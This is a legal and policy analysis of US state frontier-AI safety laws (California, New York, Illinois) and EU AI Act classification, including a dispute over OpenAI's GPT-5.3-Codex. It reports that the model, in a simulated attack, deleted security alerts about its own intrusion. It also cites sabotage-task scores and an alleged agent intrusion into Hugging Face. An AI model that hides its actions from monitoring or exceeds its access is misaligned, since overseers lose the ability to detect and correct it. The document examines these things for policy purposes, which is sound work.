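Legislators knew how much this left open. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, says the bill takes a "very light-touch approach" and sets no particular standards for the disclosures. It says developers have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The final text has only "how", which implies that a company must have some approach to each subject. But a company that wrote that it hires outside assessors "where appropriate" would have described an approach, even if it never found an appropriate case.

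The act requires a new transparency report when a company releases a "substantially modified" model, and under the sixth subject each large developer writes its own test for that. If a developer counted only modifications that took more than 10 percent of the original training compute, it could make a model much better at hacking with a smaller round of training and not have to publish a new report. A court might find that test unreasonable, but the act provides little basis for judging it. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so "substantially modified" has no definition for them.

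The act also sets no maximum level of risk. A developer may publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so state officials have no chance to read it first. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries on internal use, but it has no power to reject them or to stop a company from using a model. A developer that found an unreasonable remaining risk could release the model anyway if its framework allowed the release and it described the risk honestly. The developer could still face a negligence suit, because the act leaves existing law in place.

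### How OpenAI defined its own thresholds

Legislators acknowledged in their findings that the largest developers had already written such documents voluntarily, but thought that not all developers reported enough, or consistently enough, for the public to rely on their reports. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April, more than five months before SB 53 became law, shows how one company addressed the second and third subjects.

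OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. Before it releases a model that reaches High, the company must have safeguards against up to three risks: theft, misuse by customers, and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

| Capability | What counts as High | Safeguards OpenAI lists |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools people had in 2021 | Security; misuse, before external release |
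| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Security; misuse, for external release; misalignment, for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Security |

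Each definition depends on words that need interpretation, such as "meaningful" or "reasonably". The baselines and safeguards also differ. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about this version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. SB 53 permits all of these choices. Another developer could track different capabilities, use a single threshold or require different protections, and still comply if it published its approach and followed it.

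The framework also sets a much higher threshold for harm than the act does. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. But the act requires thresholds for risks that begin at 50 people and $1 billion in damage, and a framework built around much larger events may not identify every model that poses those risks.

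For the fourth subject, release decisions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs. Top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Leadership could therefore overrule the group without breaching the framework. For these decisions, the company prepares an internal "Safeguards Report", which resembles a safety case, and publishes a summary, but it does not have to convince a regulator.

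Some of OpenAI's commitments are stricter than anything in SB 53. For example, OpenAI has committed to halting further development if a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three categories, and not resuming until it has specified adequate safeguards. No California official could order that under the act, but once the commitment is in the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, the company is legally bound by it until it changes the framework.

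### What the act makes binding

SB 53 goes beyond a pure disclosure law because it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Section 22757.15 lists failure to do so among the violations that carry a fine. The state does not have to show that anyone was hurt or that the developer meant to violate its framework. Under SB 1047, the large fines required actual harm or an imminent threat.

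Fines depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. The act does not explain how to count violations, so if a company skipped a promised test in 12 releases, lawyers could argue about whether it had committed one violation or 12. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, not a watchdog group or an injured user.

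This design rewards vague promises. A developer that promises 100 hours of outside testing before every release and completes only 80 before one of them has violated the act, while a competitor that promises outside testing "where useful" and does none all year probably has not. A careful company's lawyers would therefore advise it to promise less than it intends to do. Publication encourages stronger promises, because journalists, customers and rivals can see which framework is weaker, and developers borrow from one another. OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its safeguards reports, and Meta's as partial inspiration for the criteria it uses to pick capabilities. Whether that pressure is strong enough depends on people reading the documents and caring about the differences.

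A developer can also revise its framework at any time, and must review it at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act sets no standard for the justification, so it might be enough for a developer to say that its competitors do not do what it had promised.

Because a company has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, it could drop a testing requirement on March 1, release a model without the test on March 2 and publish the change on March 31. The company would argue that it had complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The Attorney General could reply that the act requires compliance with a published framework, and that until March 31 the public had only the old one. The act does not settle which reading is correct. Until it published the change, the company could not tell customers that it was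 following the version on its website, because that would be a false statement about compliance.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a company says, based on careful tests that later prove flawed, that its model gives no real help with biological weapons, the exception should protect it. If its own scientists had already warned that the tests were unreliable, the statement would be hard to call reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework and fails to follow it has no equivalent defense, although a court could treat the violation as less severe.

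Outsiders have limited material for checking compliance because developers can redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What the legislature removed in 2025

Earlier versions of SB 53 gave the state more ways to check compliance and punish violations. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, but legislators narrowed it to answer opponents, in amendments made on and before September 5, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended. Anthropic and a coalition of labor, civil society and AI safety groups supported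 it.

Legislators' largest cut to the bill was the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030. An auditor could have checked whether staff followed the framework. Without one, the Attorney General depends on employees who come forward, outsiders who find contradictions in public documents, and demands for information once the state has reason to suspect something. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies often hire outside specialists to test their models, and these specialists may be among the first to notice that a promised test never happened.

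The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Under the earlier version, a company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold would have had to publish and follow a full framework. Now it only has to publish the basic report and meet the other lighter duties.

The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Even $10 million would have been only 2 percent of the new revenue threshold.

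Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature every year. The committee's list includes several smaller concessions: the bill stopped covering models below the compute threshold, required actual harm before some kinds of incident had to be reported, and gained the good-faith exception. Companies would have had to publish their assessments of internal use, but instead they give the state confidential summaries.

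Not all of these changes weakened the bill's central idea. Confidential reporting has a justification, because a company can hardly publish a frank assessment of how its unreleased models might escape its control without helping people who want to exploit the weakness. The loss of the audits is harder to defend, because the remaining law depends on companies following their own frameworks, and audits were the only routine check on whether they do.

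### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of breaching the compliance duty came about five weeks after the act took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long computing tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three cyber evaluations. In one, it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

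The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). Under the framework, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

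In its defense, OpenAI wrote in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had "long-range autonomy". The framework defines this as the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction, enough to carry out a serious threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

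The relevant table in the framework lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The risk column describes a model that could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, bypass the company's controls and so undermine its efforts against every other risk. The safeguards column calls for protections against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, without making them conditional on long-range autonomy.

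The Midas Project's interpretation is more natural than OpenAI's. The individual entries in the column begin with "Require", and a reader who looked up what a High cyber model needs would find the misalignment safeguards there without qualification. OpenAI's reading does have some support. The framework requires safeguards that minimize the "associated risk", and if that risk arises only in an autonomous model, a less autonomous one might not need them. The column's heading also calls its contents "guidelines".

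If the safeguards were required, OpenAI had probably not met the requirement. It monitored its staff's use of its coding models only after the fact. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, because it could not prevent harm as it happened.

If the safeguards were required only for autonomous models, the question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to need them, and the evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage cyber scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI, however, interpreted the model's simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts about its own intrusion. US government testers found that it was still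 producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. None of these tests measured long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

OpenAI could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also could not measure long-range autonomy well, but there it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. The Midas Project objected to this too, noting that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage. The model's average best score on sabotage tasks was 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, although its tendency to act covertly remained low. Apollo thought that such gains could weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do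 harm.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. He criticized OpenAI for neither following the plan nor updating it before the release. OpenAI could easily have added the autonomy condition to the safeguards column, published the new version with a sentence of explanation, and released the model with little risk under the act. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law required so little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

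A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. The act does not specify whether to follow the developer's intention, the ordinary meaning of the words or the reading that best protects the public. If courts accepted a developer's later explanation of any unclear passage it wrote, the duty to comply would be much weaker. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Treating frameworks the same way would give developers a reason to write them carefully, but it would also add to their reasons to promise less.

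The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment, even to confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI that November over a different event, the intrusion by the company's AI agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Both resemble violations of SB 53, but the complaint's caption lists only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance.

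The older laws offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. But for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter far more than the fine.

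Bonta also complained that the state had been able to learn little, alleging that OpenAI had answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. SB 53 did not give Bonta an auditor's report that he could use to check either account.

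## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315: added duties for large developers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill had much in common with the vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and on March 27, 2026 she signed an amendment that adopted most of SB 53 and added further duties. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which uses the same thresholds as California and New York and also requires a yearly independent audit.

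### The text that passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition closely followed SB 1047 and covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The second covered a model produced from one of these by "knowledge distillation", if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. Distillation uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller model with similar abilities.

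The distillation route partly addressed Newsom's objection that a small model can be as dangerous as a large one. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier for SB 1047, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the main compute threshold.

But the duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Anyone who had trained a model of the first kind had already spent that much. A start-up that distilled another company's frontier model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties until it had trained 17 such models. The $5 million route therefore mostly affected smaller models from companies that the bill already covered.

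Section 1421 of the bill barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose use or release posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included a developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

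A large developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place, publish a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Courts would have had no list of factors for deciding when a risk was unreasonable, whereas SB 1047 listed four for judging reasonable care.

Under the RAISE bill, the attorney general could only sue, and a judge would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* therefore overstated the attorney general's power when it objected to "extraordinary discretion" over that decision. Still, developers would have had little guidance until the first judgment. Hochul similarly complained in her signing memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements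 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, lists an annual audit and whistleblower protections among the original law's requirements. Both were in an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill, but legislators removed them before the June vote.

### What the March 2026 amendment changed

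The amendment, bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed and replaced the original article.

| Subject | June 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
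| Who has the full set of duties | A developer that has spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Smaller developers | No duties | Basic transparency reports, incident reports and a ban on false statements, without fines |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
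| Test records | Detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Available | Not among the listed remedies |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final law adds duties for some companies and removes them for others, compared with the June text. A start-up with no sales and a $150 million training run would have had every duty in the June text. Under the final law it has only the lighter duties, and the state can't fine it for breaking them. The final law doesn't cover distilled models unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

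The final law covers some high-revenue companies that the June text would have missed because their training runs cost too little. Suppose a company has $2 billion in revenue and performs a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $1 per chip-hour. The run costs about $83 million, so the June text would not have covered the company, but the final law does. For companies with high revenue, the amendment removed the cost condition, which would have weakened the law as computing got cheaper.

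Under the June text, a company that became a large developer would have stayed one, because its total spending on compute can only grow. Under the revenue test, a company can lose that status if its revenue falls. As in California, revenue counts only from the following January.

The most significant provisions removed from New York's RAISE Act were the ban on release and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. Like California, New York now lets each developer decide whether to release a model under the developer's own safety framework.

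The final law also reduces what the state can learn in two smaller ways. The June text let officials demand the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, and the final law has no equivalent provision. The June text also required developers to report the theft of a model's parameters if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

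### What New York adds to California's law

A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", compared with 15 days in California. The term covers four events:

- access to a model's parameters, or tampering or theft, that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
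- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk.

The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report is short and must give the incident's date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can therefore report before it understands the cause. It may file an amended report later but does not have to.

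The public will not see these reports because they are exempt from New York's public records law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) focuses on this exemption. From January 2028, the state will produce a yearly report with anonymized totals. Officials may pass individual reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

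Large frontier developers must also register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, they must have a current disclosure statement and pay their share of the state's costs. The statement lists the company's names, offices and contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other important details change.

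Registration gives officials no stated power to turn a company away because its model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reads the general penalty section as also covering a missing statement, which would allow a fine of up to $1 million. This reading is sound because the section penalizes large developers that fail to transmit a required document.

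Unlike California, New York has no special whistleblower rules for AI safety staff, who must rely on the state's general employment law.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline to register. The state opened its online portal on November 10, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to be among the companies that must use it, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), though the law names no company. The state must publish a list of the companies that file, which will show which ones accept that they are above both thresholds. This is a useful check because the system depends on self-reporting. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week after the portal opened.

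### Whether New York's new office can limit developers' discretion

The legislature created an office to administer the law within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The department has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Unlike the California agency that receives reports under SB 53, DIGIT can write rules.

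Section 1429 authorizes the office to adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the law. The office may also consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as information after an incident, or to send it their safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. That looks right for rules about what developers must disclose, but the authority looks much narrower for rules about how safe their models must be.

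New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten subjects that SB 53 lists, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two duties as identical, but a regulation could define "in detail." The office could, for example, require each framework to name the company's tests, the scores that lead to extra safeguards and the amount of access that outside assessors receive. A company that promises outside testing "where appropriate" would then have to explain when it considers testing appropriate.

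Such a rule could be enforceable because the attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document". The office could also define what counts as a "substantially modified" model for smaller frontier developers, which SB 53 does not do.

These rules would make it harder for developers to gain from vague promises, but developers would still choose their own tests and passing scores. The law refers to capability thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and legislators had just deliberately removed the ban on release and the duty to have appropriate safeguards. If the office set a maximum score or ordered a particular safeguard, it would be restoring by regulation what they had removed, and a developer would have a strong argument that the office had exceeded its powers.

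Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported in September (2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The AI oversight office could probably make companies disclose whether and how they can shut a model down. A duty to build a shutdown mechanism, like the one in SB 1047, would probably need a new statute, which the office can recommend in its yearly report to the governor and legislature.

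### Who Illinois SB 315 covers

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

Illinois SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the same thresholds as the other two states' laws: more than 10^26 operations for a frontier model, and more than $500 million in yearly revenue for a large frontier developer.

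Most duties begin on January 1, 2027, but Illinois does not require large developers to have a safety framework until 2028. The delay makes little practical difference to a company that already publishes one for California.

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
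| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Specific power for an agency to add reporting rules | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower rules for AI safety staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

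The framework duties are so similar that a developer can write one document for all three states, but must follow the strictest version of each remaining rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also went further than California on whistleblowers, for example by letting safety staff use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

### What the Illinois auditor tests

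From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". For a developer that qualifies later, the duty starts 90 days after it qualifies. If a developer's revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty starts on April 1.

Section 10 requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal risk assessments and avoid false statements. The auditor therefore tests whether the framework covers the ten required subjects and whether the company did what it promised. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes the task as an audit of compliance with the framework requirements, although its opening line refers more loosely to "safety audits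 of frontier AI models". No provision requires the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe.

A company's framework might require extra safeguards if a model scores above 60 percent on a test of biological weapons knowledge. If its new model scores 55 percent and the company releases it without those safeguards, the auditor can check whether staff ran the test on the right version of the model, recorded the score correctly and followed the rule. The company would still have complied even if the auditor's own biologists think the danger begins at 40 percent.

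The act requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its protections before a release. The developer judges whether the protections are adequate, and the auditor checks only that the review took place as described.

An auditor can assess the substance indirectly in three ways. First, the audit covers the ban on materially misleading statements, so if the company in the example had announced that its model posed no biological risk, the auditor would have to consider whether that claim was reasonable. Second, the audit report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Third, an auditor could conclude that an extremely vague framework does not "describe" the company's approach.

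Section 17 of the act gives some support to a broader reading. It lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime only if that regime requires audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". This suggests that legislators had the quality of risk assessments in mind, but the evidence is weak because the section that creates the audit duty refers only to compliance. The incident-reporting duty is in a different section, outside the scope of the required audit.

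The audit would still have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have established which safeguards the company had used, and would have had to decide whether the framework required them. The public would have had an outside opinion on that question instead of competing interpretations of a table. If a company uses one framework nationwide, an Illinois audit report could also give the attorneys general of California and New York evidence of a violation in their own states.

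Audits may also strengthen developers' incentive, already present under SB 53, to make only a few general promises. New York's office could counter this with rules on how detailed the promises must be, but Illinois legislators gave their agency no comparable power.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The act prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must disclose any conflicts of interest in the report.

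These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but auditors still have a commercial reason to please the developers that hire them. The state does not approve or assign auditors, and a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire someone else the next. Few companies are large enough to need this audit, so losing one client could badly hurt a specialist firm. The act does not define "financial interest" or specify whether an auditor may sell other services to the company it audits.

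The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none. SB 1047's auditors would have worked under binding state rules. In Illinois, the first auditors and their clients will strongly influence what a normal audit looks like, including how serious a failure must be to count as a "material deviation" from the requirements.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act gives officials a right to see the report only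 "with redactions", so the auditor may know considerably more than the state. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

Skipping the audit is a violation, but an unfavorable audit report carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general would have to bring a case for the underlying violation, with the same maximum fines as in New York. Despite these weaknesses, the audit gives outsiders a regular check on whether companies keep their promises, and no other American frontier AI law requires one. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, according to DLA Piper (2026).

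### Federal attempts to override the state laws

All three state laws had survived federal efforts to override them as of early December 2026. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). The White House then urged Congress to preempt, or override, state laws, but Cooley advised companies that those laws would bind them until Congress or the courts acted. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that leading developers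 would face audits twice a year in exchange, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless Congress or a court intervenes first.

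## The EU AI Act: how a model is classed as a systemic risk

The EU AI Act classes a model as a systemic risk based on what it can do, and treats compute only as evidence. A training run above 10^25 operations creates a rebuttable presumption that the model meets the legal test. In the American laws, compute is part of the legal definition, so a company above the threshold can't escape its status by showing that its model is weak. The EU Act has no cost or revenue condition, so it can cover a start-up with no sales.

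### A test that moves with the leading models

Under the Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is the model's "provider", wherever the company is based. Providers of all general-purpose models have basic duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3 would qualify, but a speech transcription tool trained with 10^24 operations would not, because it does only one kind of task.

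Providers of systemic-risk models have heavier duties, such as testing and incident reporting. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classed as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

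The Act's definition compares models only with each other. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that the definition does not refer to a fixed level of ability and that it expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. A model can therefore fall outside the systemic-risk class because its competitors have improved, even if it is more capable than every model that worried legislators when they wrote the Act. That is an odd result for a safety law, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous when a better one appears. The reference to evolving risks gives the Commission some room to keep such a model in the class.

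The threshold, by contrast, is fixed until someone changes it. As leading models improve, more models may cross 10^25 operations without being among the most advanced, and their providers will have better grounds to contest the presumption.

The Act also leaves a gap below the threshold. Read literally, Article 51 classes any model with high-impact capabilities as a systemic risk, whatever its compute. But the European Commission has not yet specified benchmarks for measuring those capabilities, and it says in its answers to companies' questions that it does not expect providers below 10^25 operations to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. A company that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 operations could rely on that answer, but it would have no guarantee, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union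 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Notice before training starts

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Providers usually learn that they will meet the condition before they do. They reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. A company that decides on January 5 to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations has until January 19 to notify the Commission, although the model may not exist for months.

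If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use for as long as it develops the model. At the chip speed assumed earlier for SB 1047, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days.

The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider calculated it. Providers send the notification through a secure EU platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

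These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it and can classify the model without the provider's cooperation. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

That transition period can also cover newer releases, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the company sells later versions under new names. Suppose a company put a model on the market in May 2025 and, after a year of further training, launches a much stronger version in December 2026. If both come from the same pre-training run, the company still has until August 2027 to bring the new version into compliance. The Commission acknowledges that the transition period may cover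 some current releases, and that identifying them may require unpublished technical details. It chose the broad definition because it could not yet find a good way to distinguish a minor update from a new model.

The same definition also makes the threshold stricter because it counts compute accumulated over a model's life. A provider that uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and later adds 3 × 10^24 of further training reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^25 and must notify the Commission, even if customers have been using the model for a year.

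### How a provider can contest the classification

With its notification, a provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. To rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, its arguments must call that presumption "manifestly" into question, so raising a reasonable doubt is probably not enough.

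The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider should submit benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. A forecast might use the results of smaller training runs to predict how the full-size model will score. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, such as:

- its architecture and number of parameters;
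- the amount of training data and how the provider selected and processed it;
- the training methods;
- the kinds of input and output it handles, and how much text it can consider at once;
- the tools it is likely to use.

The Commission weighs this material against how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A company whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and scores well behind the leaders on benchmarks has a plausible case against classification. If the model had the same scores but was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to explain why it performed so poorly with that much compute.

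Timing is a difficulty, as it was with SB 1047's early exemption. Under the Act, a provider submits its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts. The European Commission has eased the problem by saying that it may consider later information and that its decision may set conditions for reconsidering the question.

A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model presents no systemic risk. The Commission leaves little room for this argument and does not accept safeguards as a reason. In its view, a model with strong safeguards still presents a systemic risk, though perhaps an acceptable one. For example, a provider could not avoid classification by training its model to refuse every question about weapons, though it could later cite the refusals to show that it was managing the risk.

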